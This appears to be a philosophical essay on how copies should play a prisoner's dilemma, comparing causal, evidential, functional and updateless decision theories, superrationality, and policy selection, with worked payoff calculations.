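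People who work on updateless decision theory disagree about this. According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, the strong and perhaps original view is that you should act on the commitments you would have made as early as possible, even before you existed, in case somebody reasoned about your code when deciding whether to create you. The post's objection is that you would then be choosing commitments knowing only what you could work out about the universe by pure reason. Any flaw in your starting beliefs would affect everything you did afterwards.

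Stopping at some point in your actual life isn't much better. As a child you may have belonged to a religion you have since rejected, and you probably don't want to follow the policy you would have chosen then. You want a standpoint that keeps most of what you know now but leaves out the fact that causes the trouble, and you may never have been in that position. Suppose a predictor's offer depends on whether a certain digit of pi is odd, and you already knew the digit when you heard of the offer. There was no time when you knew the terms but not the digit, so you have to construct the standpoint, and it is unclear what should guide you.

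Setting aside what it knows doesn't help a CDT agent against a copy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that updatelessness makes no difference in twin games. Even if the agent ignores the copy's existence, its commitment still can't causally affect the copy's choice.

CDT recommends cooperation only if the commitment is made at a time when it can causally affect both agents. For copies with a common ancestor, there was such a time. For the two machines, you would have to invent one, perhaps by imagining a single designer who built both and wanted both to do well. That designer would make them cooperate, but this follows from assuming that one choice settles what both machines do and that the chooser cares about both, not from when the choice is made.

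### Does an earlier self have any authority?

Suppose the copies had an ancestor that would have committed to cooperating but never did. Does that give the copies a reason to cooperate now?

On one view, time-slice rationality, the timing doesn't matter. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody, 2019) defines this as the view that all the fundamental requirements of rationality concern how you are at a single time, not how your attitudes or acts fit together over time. The main motivation is that being rational means doing what makes most sense from your own perspective, and what you wanted last week isn't part of your perspective today.

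Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, reaches this view by asking what counts as an option. For rationality to guide you, an option must be something you can do and believe you can do, and your options must depend only on your present beliefs and desires. Hedden argues that only the decisions you can make now meet these conditions. A sequence of acts spread over years isn't an option, so it can't be irrational, even if each act in it was open to you.

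Hedden applies this to the Russian Nobleman, a case from Parfit. A young leftist will inherit $100,000 at sixty, and he knows that by then he will be a fervent rightist. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he can give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. Each donation looks best to him when he makes it, whatever he does at the other time. But the two donations cancel out, and at both ages he would prefer neither donation to both. Hedden points out that this is a prisoner's dilemma between a man's younger and older selves. Philosophers commonly say that two prisoners who both defect have each acted rationally, even though they end up worse off, and Hedden says the same about the two selves.

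Hedden thinks the nobleman makes a mistake if he knows he can bind himself now to settle both donations and doesn't. By the same reasoning, an ancestor that could have bound its copies and didn't was irrational, but the copies have no duty to make up for it.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude from their infinite puzzles that ideally rational agents need an ability to bind themselves, and Schwarz has some sympathy with this idea. The ability would help an ancestor, but not followers of CDT who are already separate, because they would bind themselves to defecting.

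DiGiovanni argues against updateless decision theory using Hedden's view that your earlier and later selves are different decision-makers with different evidence, even if they share values. Your earlier self may be able to bind your later self, and should do so when it helps, but merely forming an intention doesn't bind anyone. DiGiovanni compares forming an intention to announcing that you support a social norm, which doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

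DiGiovanni quotes Joe Carlsmith on the opposite intuition. If you were the hitchhiker in the desert, you would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off your arm in town unless you paid, so Carlsmith asks why you wouldn't just pay. DiGiovanni answers with another story. Your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you safe in town with the driver, who is frail and harmless. The driver demands that she burn $5. It would be strange to ask why she doesn't just burn it, since that wouldn't make you any safer.

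DiGiovanni accepts that it might be worth convincing yourself in advance that updatelessness is rational. The worry is that people then rely on it in cases where no earlier self existed who could have wanted to bind them. The two machines seem to be such a case, since they never had an ancestor who would have wanted both of them to cooperate.

None of this shows that copies should defect. Under time-slice rationality, the ancestor has no authority over the copies, but each copy still has to evaluate its own present choice. An evidential theorist who ignores the past entirely will still cooperate. Hedden writes expected utility in its evidential form, but says that the difference from the causal form doesn't matter for the argument about options. When an agent plays against a copy, however, that difference determines whether it cooperates or defects.

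### The reply from dynamic consistency

The usual reply is that a good theory shouldn't put you in conflict with your earlier self. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. CDT fails this test because an agent following it would stop using it for future dilemmas as soon as possible, but keep using it for those already under way. Burgess and Joyce, two causal theorists they mention, accept this and hold that it is rational to be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of action endorses.

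*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* gives a more exact version of the principle. A plan is choosable if you could rationally settle on it in advance, knowing you would follow it. It is implementable if, at each step, you could rationally do what it prescribes. Dynamic consistency says that the choosable plans are exactly the implementable ones. The post defends CDT's violation of this principle. It argues that you control only what you do now, so you should treat your future acts like those of another person, and that two prisoners can each make their best individual choice without getting a good outcome as a pair.

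In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz describes a case where a follower of CDT is better off without the ability to plan. A predictor puts $100 in a box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take a second, empty box as well. You can also let a coin toss decide, and the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. You then bet on whether the predictor correctly predicted how many boxes you took. If you bet that it did, you win $25 if you're right and lose $75 if you're wrong. If you bet that it didn't, you win $75 if you're right and lose $25 if you're wrong.

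On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, someone who chooses one step at a time takes one box, bets on the predictor and gets $125. Someone who chooses both steps together can't settle on that plan, because once they were confident that the box held $100, they would expect $175 from taking both boxes and betting against the predictor. The only plan they can stick to is tossing the coin and betting against the predictor, which is worth $75 on average. This is a problem for anyone who thinks it always helps to act on the plan you would have chosen. But someone who could bind themselves before the prediction would choose the plan worth $125, so the timing of the commitment matters here too.

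Doody tries to explain why inconsistency over time looks irrational even if it isn't. Suppose you pay a nickel to swap your banana for an apple, then another nickel to swap back. This looks foolish, although each trade may have suited you at the time. Doody suggests that we all want to be able to tell a flattering and believable story about ourselves, and that you passed up a chance to hide your change of heart. If this is right, our intuitions about consistency come from social life, and we shouldn't trust them much when we imagine agents who care only about their payoffs. I find this plausible as an account of the fruit trades, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who object that CDT itself recommends abandoning CDT.

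Their complaint applies to an ancestor that follows CDT, since it would rewrite itself before noon if it could. The more exact principle has less force here, because Schwarz restricts it to agents whose basic desires stay the same. If the copies care only about themselves, their desires are narrower than the ancestor's and the principle doesn't apply. If they still care about each other as the ancestor did, they cooperate under CDT anyway, so there is no inconsistency.

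Even the broader complaint fails in the case of the two machines. If they follow CDT, they prefer to defect against each other from when they are switched on until they play, and neither would ever want to rewrite itself to cooperate with the other. CDT is consistent over time in this case, and both machines get 0.

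## What follows if one action is chosen for both copies?

The two machines get 0 because each compares its acts while holding the other's act fixed. If they choose jointly, each assumes instead that the other will do whatever it does, which shortens the payoff table. Two exact copies with no randomness can't end up with one cooperating and the other defecting, so the payoffs of 2 and −1 drop out:

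| What you both do | What you each get |
|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 |
| Defect | 0 |

If one action is chosen for both copies, cooperating is better by 1. This argument doesn't depend on ancestors or earlier commitments, so it applies to the two machines as well as to copies that split this morning. It does require a reason for treating the copy's act as if it came with yours, and people have offered quite different reasons.

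### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, appeals to the nature of reasoning. The book reprints magazine columns from 1983, for which Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect). Each friend's choice counted as their move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, both friends got $3 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 in total if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

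Hofstadter argues that if reasoning settles what to do, it gives everyone the same answer, just as 507 divided by 13 is 39 whoever does the division. So either all rational players cooperate or all defect. Each player gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, so they cooperate. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way and rely on the others to do the same.

This can look like a belief in magic, especially if the others have already sealed their answers in envelopes. Hofstadter replies by supposing that the envelopes contain answers to the division sum. If you notice at the last moment that you should have written 39 instead of 49, correcting your answer changes what you expect the others to have written, but not what they wrote.

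Fourteen friends defected and got $43 each. The six who cooperated got $15 each. The cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports weren't superrational either: one didn't want to go on record as a defector, and another had tossed a coin. A defector named Scott Buresh came closer to superrational reasoning. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and concluded that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then worked out that defecting would pay him roughly three times as much, and defected. He used his own thinking as evidence about everyone else's until the last step, where he treated his decision as separate from theirs.

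A causal decision theorist can accept that all rational players do the same thing and still say that they all defect. Hofstadter chooses between universal cooperation and universal defection by asking which would be better for everybody, and the dispute is over whether this is the right test. The argument is safer with exact copies because it doesn't depend on the claim that reason gives everyone the same answer. A copy reaches the same answer as you even if that answer is a mistake.

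### FDT and the psychological twin

Yudkowsky and Soares formalize joint choice in functional decision theory (FDT). In their example, an agent and her psychological twin get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The twins sit in separate rooms and know that they reason alike. An agent who follows FDT thinks that she and her twin are both going through this same reasoning, and asks how it should end. She gets $1,000,000 if it ends in cooperation and $1,000 if it ends in defection, so she cooperates.

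The general rule is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what she has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. "Argmax" picks the action a with the highest expected value. The *do* operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable to a chosen value, updates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged.

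FDT appears on both sides of the formula. On the left, it is the action the agent takes. On the right, it is a variable in her model of the world that stands for whatever her decision procedure outputs when given those inputs. She can consider what would follow from each possible value of this variable without knowing its actual value in advance.

The other two theories have similar formulas:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

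EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)

Under CDT, you set the variable Act, which represents what your own body does. The copy's act doesn't depend on this variable, so the copy's probability of cooperating stays at q and defecting has an expected payoff 1 higher than cooperating. Under FDT, you set the output of the procedure. Both acts depend on that output, so cooperating has the higher payoff by 1. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the difference between types and tokens. A word that occurs twice on a page is one type with two tokens, and CDT considers changing one token while FDT considers changing the type.

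The formula gives sensible advice only if the graph is right. Yudkowsky and Soares consider how to discover such a graph perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Drawing the graph is easy for exact copies but much harder for two agents who are merely similar.

### One procedure, or good evidence?

EDT doesn't use a graph, but it gives the same values as FDT against an exact copy. An FDT agent cooperates because one procedure produces both acts, while an EDT agent cooperates because its own act is evidence of what the copy does.

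The two reasons can support different actions. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms, a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On a simple reading of EDT, you shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. Under FDT, you may smoke, because the lesion neither runs your decision procedure nor contains a model of it.

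You can build a prisoner's dilemma in the same way. Suppose the other player is a machine that cooperates if it detects a certain gene in your blood, and that people with the gene nearly always cooperate. On the simple reading, an EDT agent cooperates, because cooperating is evidence that it has the gene and so that the machine will cooperate. An FDT agent defects, because the machine would respond to the gene whatever the agent's procedure concluded.

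Defenders of EDT can reply that you would notice the gene's influence on your inclinations before you chose, so you would learn nothing more about the gene from your choice. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this "tickle defence" gives a version of EDT that smokes, but they say it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If they are right, and Lewis is right that Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma are the same puzzle, that version of EDT would presumably also defect against a copy.

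EDT also has trouble with agents who are sure what they will do. If you are certain you will defect, you can't condition on cooperating, because you give it a probability of zero. The version of EDT in the formula ignores acts with zero probability, so an agent that starts out certain of defecting will defect, and so will its copy. FDT avoids this problem because you can set a variable to a value you are sure it doesn't have.

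### When joint choice recommends some defection

Joint choice doesn't always mean cooperating every time. Suppose your procedure can toss coins, and your coins fall independently of the copy's. The procedure then settles a shared probability p of cooperating. You both cooperate with probability p², you alone defect with probability p(1 − p), and you alone cooperate with the same probability. With the standard payoffs, your expected payoff is

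p² + 2p(1 − p) − p(1 − p) = p

so the best choice is p = 1. With Hofstadter's payoffs it is 1 + 3p − p², which also keeps rising until p reaches 1.

Now raise the lone defector's payoff from 2 to 5 and leave the rest alone. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but your expected payoff becomes

p² + 5p(1 − p) − p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Exactly one of you then defects 4/9 of the time, and in those cases you average 2 each, twice what you would each get if you both cooperated. Copies that choose jointly should therefore each defect a third of the time.

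According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no independent randomising beats full cooperation in a symmetric game as long as the payoff for mutual cooperation is at least the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs. In the standard game, mutual cooperation pays 1 and that average is 1/2. If the lone cooperator still gets −1, randomising can beat full cooperation once the lone defector gets more than 3. The copies would do better still if exactly one of them defected every time, but they can't arrange this unless something gives them different roles. If their randomising is also identical, as when both use the same random number generator with the same starting value, their acts always match, so randomising gains them nothing and they should cooperate.

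Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma is a more extreme case. A trillionaire offers a billion dollars to any of twenty people who sends in their name, provided that nobody else does. If they all do the same thing, nobody wins. Their best plan is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send their name only if one particular face comes up. This gives about a 38% chance that exactly one person sends their name, so each person has a nearly 2% chance of winning.

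But if your die tells you not to send your name, you have no chance of winning if you obey it, so you seem to have a reason to send your name anyway. Hofstadter replies that if you would ignore the die, you never really decided to abide by it. That is a fair point about what deciding means, but it doesn't give you a reason to abide by the die once it has landed.

Even if one action is chosen for both copies, you may not want to follow your coin. In the game with the payoff of 5, suppose your coin has told you to cooperate and you reconsider, assuming that your copy would reason the same way if its coin had said the same. Your expected payoff is now 1/3 if you cooperate, but about 0.68 if you toss again and cooperate with probability 7/12, so you would rather toss again. However, copies that reconsider this way cooperate only 7/18 of the time overall and average about 1.10, instead of the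 1.33 they would get by following the first toss.

The commitment rule helps here. It can't get copies to cooperate by itself, but if you already choose p for both of them, it has you keep to the plan that looked best before the toss.

### Is it still a prisoner's dilemma?

Many game theorists think that joint choice is a mistake. Binmore (2007), in *Game Theory*, calls it the "fallacy of the twins". The objection is that each player in a prisoner's dilemma chooses freely between two acts, so there are four possible outcomes. Removing the two in which the players act differently changes the game into a trivial choice, by one decision-maker, between payoffs of 1 and 0. If the players are free to choose, all four outcomes are possible and defection is dominant.

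Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, compares the mistake to one his mother made. When he misbehaved, she would ask what would happen if everybody behaved like that, and he would silently answer, "I am not everybody; I am just me." Binmore thinks Kant made the same mistake, and that the correct analysis of the prisoner's dilemma is trivial.

In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno uses the standard payoffs with 1 added to each, and counts a choice as rational if it is the best one given your preferences and beliefs. Suppose you believe that the other player will cooperate if you cooperate and defect if you defect. Cooperating is then rational by this definition, so anyone who disagrees has to find fault with your belief.

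Bonanno points out that the belief could be coherent. Excluding it requires a further condition, that when you suppose you act differently, you still consider exactly the same acts by the other player possible. Some theorists think this condition is part of what a payoff table means. Bonanno quotes Robert Stalnaker's view that the players choose independently, so neither player's choices can influence the other's.

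Exact copies already satisfy the requirement that neither influences the other. The condition on beliefs is stronger because it requires you to hold the copy's act fixed when you imagine changing your own. That assumption led to defection in the original derivation. If you make it part of the definition of a prisoner's dilemma, exact copies never play one, but they still have to decide what to do.

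The charge that joint choice leaves nothing to choose is harder to dismiss. Compatibilists, who think you can choose freely even in a deterministic world, reply with the example of a deterministic agent that can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. It will certainly take the $100, and you could find this out beforehand by running a copy of it. It still seems to choose, because it takes the $100 as a result of comparing the two and would have taken the $1 if the comparison had gone the other way.

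The same is true of an agent that faces its copy. Its program determines what it will do, but only through its own deliberation. The copy's presence rules out certain *pairs* of acts, but the agent can still choose either act, just as it could if it were alone. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related distinction about Newcomb's problem, between having no control over which procedure you run and having no control over what you do.

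Hofstadter, unlike the compatibilist, concedes that the letter to the twenty friends didn't really allow them a choice. He says it demanded that they reason their way to an answer, just as schoolchildren work out a division sum rather than choose its answer. The compatibilist's view seems better, because working out what to do is a large part of what we ordinarily mean by choosing. Someone who rejects compatibilism can still say that the copies have no choice, but would have to say the same of any deterministic agent, with or without a copy.

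Binmore's objection works better against Hofstadter's original proposal. The twenty people in Hofstadter's experiment were clever and received the same letter, but they gave different answers, which showed that they weren't copies of one another.

### How alike do the copies have to be?

If the other player matches your act with probability r, whichever act it is, the expected value under EDT is 2r − 1 for cooperating and 2 − 2r for defecting. Cooperating is better when r is more than 3/4, the threshold that Lewis's formula gave for the standard payoffs. For any prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is (T − S)/(T − S + R − P), where T is the lone defector's payoff, S is the lone cooperator's payoff, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and P is the payoff for mutual defection.

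| Game | T, R, P, S | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard payoffs | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 0.75 |
| With the larger temptation | 5, 1, 0, −1 | 0.857 |
| Hofstadter's letter | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.714 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares' twins | 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000, 0 | 0.5005 |

You can easily overestimate how similar you are to somebody. Among Hofstadter's friends, each defector matched 13 of the other 19 players, or 68%, which looks close to the 71% threshold. But each cooperator matched only 5 of the other 19. The defectors matched most players because most players defected, so you can't infer from this whether the others would have cooperated if a defector had.

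As before, the right choice depends on how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if you cooperate than if you defect, given everything else you know. If you have watched hundreds of people play this game, you already have a good idea of how a stranger will play, and your own choice may add very little information. The difference in probability could be tiny for two strangers, though it is very hard to estimate. It could also vary between opponents if you can observe how similar each one is to you.

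A moderate similarity can still be enough if you also care about the other player. Let C be the difference and let w again be the weight you give the other player's payoff. With the standard payoffs, you should cooperate when

C + w − wC/2 > 1/2

If C and w are both 0.3, the left side is 0.555, so you cooperate, although neither the similarity nor the concern alone would have been enough. The last term is there because the other player loses 1 by cooperating, and you now care about that loss.

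Small doubts about what others will do can also grow. In a game that Hofstadter credits to the mathematician Bob Wolf, each of twenty people can press a button for a certain $100. If nobody presses, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. If the others decide independently, holding back pays more on average only when each of them is at least 89% likely to hold back. If you waver slightly, you may realise that the others are probably wavering too, which gives you a better reason to press. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". Exact copies avoid it if they choose jointly, since each knows that if one holds back, they all will.

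### Does FDT work for agents that are only similar?

Yudkowsky and Soares intend FDT to apply to more than exact copies. They say an imperfect predictor's prediction still depends on your decision, but less strongly. But there is an argument that FDT is brittle, meaning that two agents who both try to follow it will defect against each other unless they follow it in exactly the same way.

Real agents can't follow FDT perfectly. They have to estimate expected values from samples, use rules of thumb where planning is too hard, and stop when they run out of time. Two agents will probably take different shortcuts, so they will compute different functions even if their answers usually agree. In the graph, an arrow runs from the ideal theory at the top to each agent's approximation of it, and another runs from each approximation to that agent's act.

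Under the formula, you set the output of your own procedure, which is your approximation. Your approximation doesn't affect the other agent's, so the other agent's act stays the same when you imagine changing yours. You therefore defect, as a CDT agent would. An agent using an updateless version of EDT avoids this problem because it treats its own approximation's answer as evidence about the other agent's, and it cooperates if the two are similar enough.

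With the standard payoffs, FDT recommends cooperating only if you think it more than 50% likely that both agents are using the same approximation. That probability seems far too high, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory, and even the smallest difference would mean the agents were using different approximations.

A better reply is that both agents may follow the theory exactly on easy problems and approximate it only on hard ones. The prisoner's dilemma is easy, so they would be running the same function there. This may be right for the game in the table, but it is less convincing for dilemmas that real agents are likely to meet. The agents would first have to recognise what kind of game they were in, and they might do that differently.

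The agents might also settle on a standard way of approximating the theory. For FDT, the standard would have to be extraordinarily precise, and an agent with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one. A looser standard would make the agents more similar without making them identical. On this reading, that is enough for EDT but not for FDT.

Perhaps each agent could reason as if it were setting the output of the *ideal* theory. Knowing that both are trying to follow that theory, each would count itself as having partial control over the other, depending on how accurately the other follows it. This would restore cooperation if both agents were accurate enough, but neither actually computes the ideal theory, and nobody has shown that the reasoning is legitimate.

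All this assumes that agents begin with an ideal theory and simplify it. They might instead begin with a few crude principles and improve them over time. Two such agents could turn out so different that defecting would be right even under EDT, so this possibility doesn't particularly favour either theory.

The most promising reply is to question the graph. We model a decision procedure as a single variable because this helps us predict what will happen, and no rule requires a separate variable for every slightly different program. You could use one variable for what this sort of reasoning concludes about prisoner's dilemmas, and allow for some error between that conclusion and each agent's act. FDT would then recommend cooperation between sufficiently similar agents, much as EDT does.

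That seems a reasonable way to use the theory, but you still have to decide how broad the variable should be. If it is too broad, you will cooperate with strangers who have little in common with you, and if it is too narrow, you will cooperate only with exact copies. An EDT agent has to estimate how strongly its choice is correlated with the other agent's, which is already difficult. An FDT agent also has to decide which correlations come from a shared procedure.

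### Which of the copy's acts is the same as yours?

Joint choice also relies on knowing what it means for two players to do the same thing, which causes the identifiability problem.

Suppose you and an exact copy each call heads or tails. In the first game, you each get 1 if your calls match and 0 if they differ. Your copy will make the same call as you, so you get 1 whichever side you choose. In the second game, you each get 1 if your calls differ and 0 if they match, so choosing either side for certain gets you 0. The best you can do is toss a coin, which gets you 1/2 on average if your coin is independent of the copy's.

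In standard game theory, the two tables describe the same game, because swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for the second player turns the first table into the second. Renaming options isn't supposed to change how a rational player should play. But this renaming halves what superrational players can get, because they rely on a link between the two players' options that isn't in the payoffs.

People who work on distributed computing, where many processors run the same program, may not find this surprising. They treat getting identical processors to agree and getting them to differ as separate problems, and they know that the second is harder. To make two copies differ, they can have each copy toss n coins, write the results as a number, and send it to the other. The copy with the smaller number calls heads and the other calls tails. If the numbers are equal, each tosses once more and calls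 the result. The two calls differ with probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so a few dozen tosses make failure very unlikely. Without independent coins, exchanging messages would not help, because each copy would receive the same message it sent.

So the reasoning seems correct in both games, and superrationality won't give us a tidier game theory than the one we have. To choose as if choosing for both players, you have to say which of the other player's acts corresponds to yours. This isn't a problem for exact copies playing for the standard payoffs, since they have the same instructions and "cooperate" means the same thing to both. It becomes a serious problem when the players have different options or want different things, because the payoff table doesn't show which acts correspond.

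## What follows if the choice is a rule from observations to actions?

Two copies that have to call different sides of a coin can't reliably do it if they receive identical inputs, because they both make the same call. Suppose one copy learns that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. They still can't talk or toss coins, but they would succeed every time by both following the rule "call heads if you are number 1 and tails if you are number 2". This is a response rule, which maps what an agent observes to what it does.

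In 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, used a game like this to correct his earlier version of updateless decision theory (UDT). The corrected method, often called "policy selection", helps copies that observe different things. It doesn't by itself make them cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent can choose a whole response rule and still hold the copy's rule fixed while it compares its options.

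### UDT 1.0

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes an agent as a program S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns its decision as a string Y. The agent models the world as another program that runs S at various points. When it receives X, it works out how the world would go for each possible output if S returned that output whenever it received X, and picks the output with the highest expected utility.

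Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write this version, now known as UDT 1.0, as

π\*(o) = argmaxₐ Eₚ(u | π\*(o) = a)

Here o is the observation, a is an action, u is utility, and p is what the agent believed before it observed anything. π\* is the agent's own response rule, so "π\*(o) = a" means "I do a when I observe o".

Their example is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. When you see heads, you refuse under both CDT and EDT, because paying now only loses you $10. Under UDT 1.0 you pay, because before the toss, paying on heads has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10, or $45, while refusing has an expected value of $0.

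Evaluating a rule from the standpoint you had before your observations doesn't stop you from learning from them. Dai describes an agent that predicts the colour of each ball as it comes out of an urn of five red and five white balls. The best rule gives red a probability equal to the share of red balls left in the urn, as ordinary updating would.

How much you should update sometimes depends on what the predictor does. Demski and colleagues change the mugging so that the coin has an unknown bias and you see some practice tosses first. If the predictor predicts what you would do after the tosses you actually saw, you should pay only if you think the probability of heads is below 10/11. If it instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay no matter which tosses you saw.

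### The numbered copies and UDT 1.1

UDT 1.0 works less well when the right action after one observation depends on what you would do after another. Suppose the numbered copies each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose alike. Copy 1 considers what its program should return on the input "1". If it thinks the program is equally likely to return A or B on the input "2", both choices have an expected payoff of 1/2. Copy 2 faces the same tie. If their program breaks ties alphabetically, they both choose A and get 0.

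Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, is to choose the whole response rule at once:

π\* = argmax_π Eₚ(u | π\* = π)

The agent then looks up its observation in the winning rule and does what the rule prescribes. For the numbered copies there are four rules:

| Number 1 chooses | Number 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| A | B | 1 |
| B | A | 1 |
| B | B | 0 |

Two rules tie for best, but breaking the tie alphabetically does no harm. Both copies pick the same rule, and it gives them different options because they observe different things.

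In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) describes the change in terms of what the agent has to estimate. Under UDT 1.0, the agent estimates the probability of each possible history of the world if its program returns Y on input X, while under UDT 1.1 it estimates that probability if its program implements a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. The UDT 1.1 calculation doesn't depend on the actual input, so the agent could do it once and then look up the answers.

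UDT 1.0 can also fail when no options are tied. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that presses a red or a green button, has its memory erased, and then chooses again after being told that this is its second try. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it presses green on the other try with probability g, and its present choice doesn't change g. Green is then worth 10g and red is worth 5(1 − g), so red is better if g is below 1/3. An agent that expects to press red will therefore press red both times and get $5. Under UDT 1.1, it would compare the four possible rules and press green both times.

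UDT 1.0 does worse when the agent knows which try it is on. If the two tries looked identical, a single output would apply to both, and the agent would press green each time.

You could defend UDT 1.0 by giving the agent better starting beliefs, but whoever supplied them would have to solve the game first. If the agent already believes that its program returns A on "1" and B on "2", the copy that sees "1" will choose A and the copy that sees "2" will choose B.

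However, choosing a whole rule takes a lot of computation, since two actions and twenty possible observations already give more than a million rules to compare. It also coordinates an agent only with itself. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out that separate updateless agents may still choose incompatible rules.

### The guard and the inmate

The same difficulty can arise in a prisoner's dilemma if the copies learn that they have different roles. Suppose somebody copies a deterministic agent and tells one copy that it is the guard and the other that it is the inmate. They play for the standard payoffs, except that the guard gets an extra 1 whatever happens. This bonus doesn't change the incentives, so each copy still gains 1 by defecting if the other's act stays the same.

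In Yudkowsky and Soares's published version of FDT, you choose by setting the output of your decision procedure for the input you received. If you are the guard, you set the output for "guard". The inmate's act depends on the output for "inmate", which is a separate variable that your choice doesn't change, so you defect. The inmate reasons the same way. The guard gets 1 and the inmate gets 0, whereas they would have got 2 and 1 if both had cooperated.

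When you set a variable with the *do* operator, you cut its links to whatever would normally have determined it. So even though the guard's and the inmate's outputs come from the same habits of thought, you can't use those habits to infer the inmate's output from the guard's.

This is a problem for the printed formula, not for the version of FDT that its authors favour. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer to choose among response rules, and that this makes a difference in certain multi-agent dilemmas. In the guard and inmate game, this version compares four rules:

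| Guard | Inmate | Guard gets | Inmate gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If you score the rules as if you did not yet know your role and were equally likely to have either, you use the last column and choose cooperation for both. But if you know that you are the guard and count only the guard's payoff, the best rule has the guard defect and the inmate cooperate. For an inmate who counts only the inmate's payoff, the best rule is the reverse. Each follows the rule that is best for itself, so both defect. Choosing a response rule helps here only if you also score it *ex ante*.

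With these payoffs, an agent that scores actions from before it knows its role would cooperate even without choosing a whole rule. If the guard cooperates, it loses 1 and the inmate gains 2, so the average of their payoffs rises by 1/2 whatever the inmate does. FDT's formula doesn't condition on what you have observed, so you could read it as using this average, and it would then recommend cooperation. The claim that FDT as printed defects assumes that the guard counts only the guard's payoff.

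Choosing whole rules matters more if a lone cooperator loses 3 instead of 1. The average is still 1.5 if both cooperate and 0.5 if both defect, but it is now 0 if only one cooperates. If you choose only the guard's action and expect the inmate to defect, cooperating averages 0 and defecting averages 0.5, so you defect. The same reasoning leads the inmate to defect if you expect the guard to. If you compare whole rules instead, you find that cooperating in both roles is best, with an average of 1.5.

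A lone agent can face the same kind of problem. Suppose you wake up in either a red room or a blue one and press A or B. A predictor works out what you would have pressed in the other room and pays you only if the two choices differ. This is the numbered-copies game with a prediction in place of the second copy.

### Two choices that "policy selection" runs together

When people say that an agent selects policies, they may mean that it chooses a response rule instead of an action. They may also mean that it chooses for its copy as well as for itself. You can do either without the other. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where exact copies move at the same time, the combinations come out like this:

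| | Copy's choice held fixed | Copy's choice moves with yours |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose an action** | CDT: both defect and get 0 | EDT, UDT 1.0, FDT as printed: both cooperate and get 1 |
| **You choose a response rule** | Updateless CDT: both defect and get 0 | Updateless EDT, UDT 1.1, FDT with response rules: both cooperate and get 1 |

The copies have nothing to observe, so a response rule for this game contains only one instruction. The rows therefore give the same results, and whether the copies cooperate depends entirely on the column.

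*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* makes the same separation by treating FDT as CDT with two changes. An FDT agent chooses a decision rule instead of an action, and it assumes that changing its own rule also changes its twin's. Updateless CDT makes only the first change, so it still defects against a twin.

Soares and Fallenstein likewise identify two separate ideas in UDT, and their blackmail cases show why CDT needs both. In the simplest case, a researcher predicts from the agent's code whether it would pay to have a computer virus switched off, and releases the virus only if it would. A CDT agent that chooses its response rule before its code leaks will refuse to pay, so the researcher won't release the virus. But even an updateless CDT agent pays the rogue researcher described earlier, who already has its original code. To refuse, it would have to assume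 that the agent the researcher is modelling will make the same choice it does.

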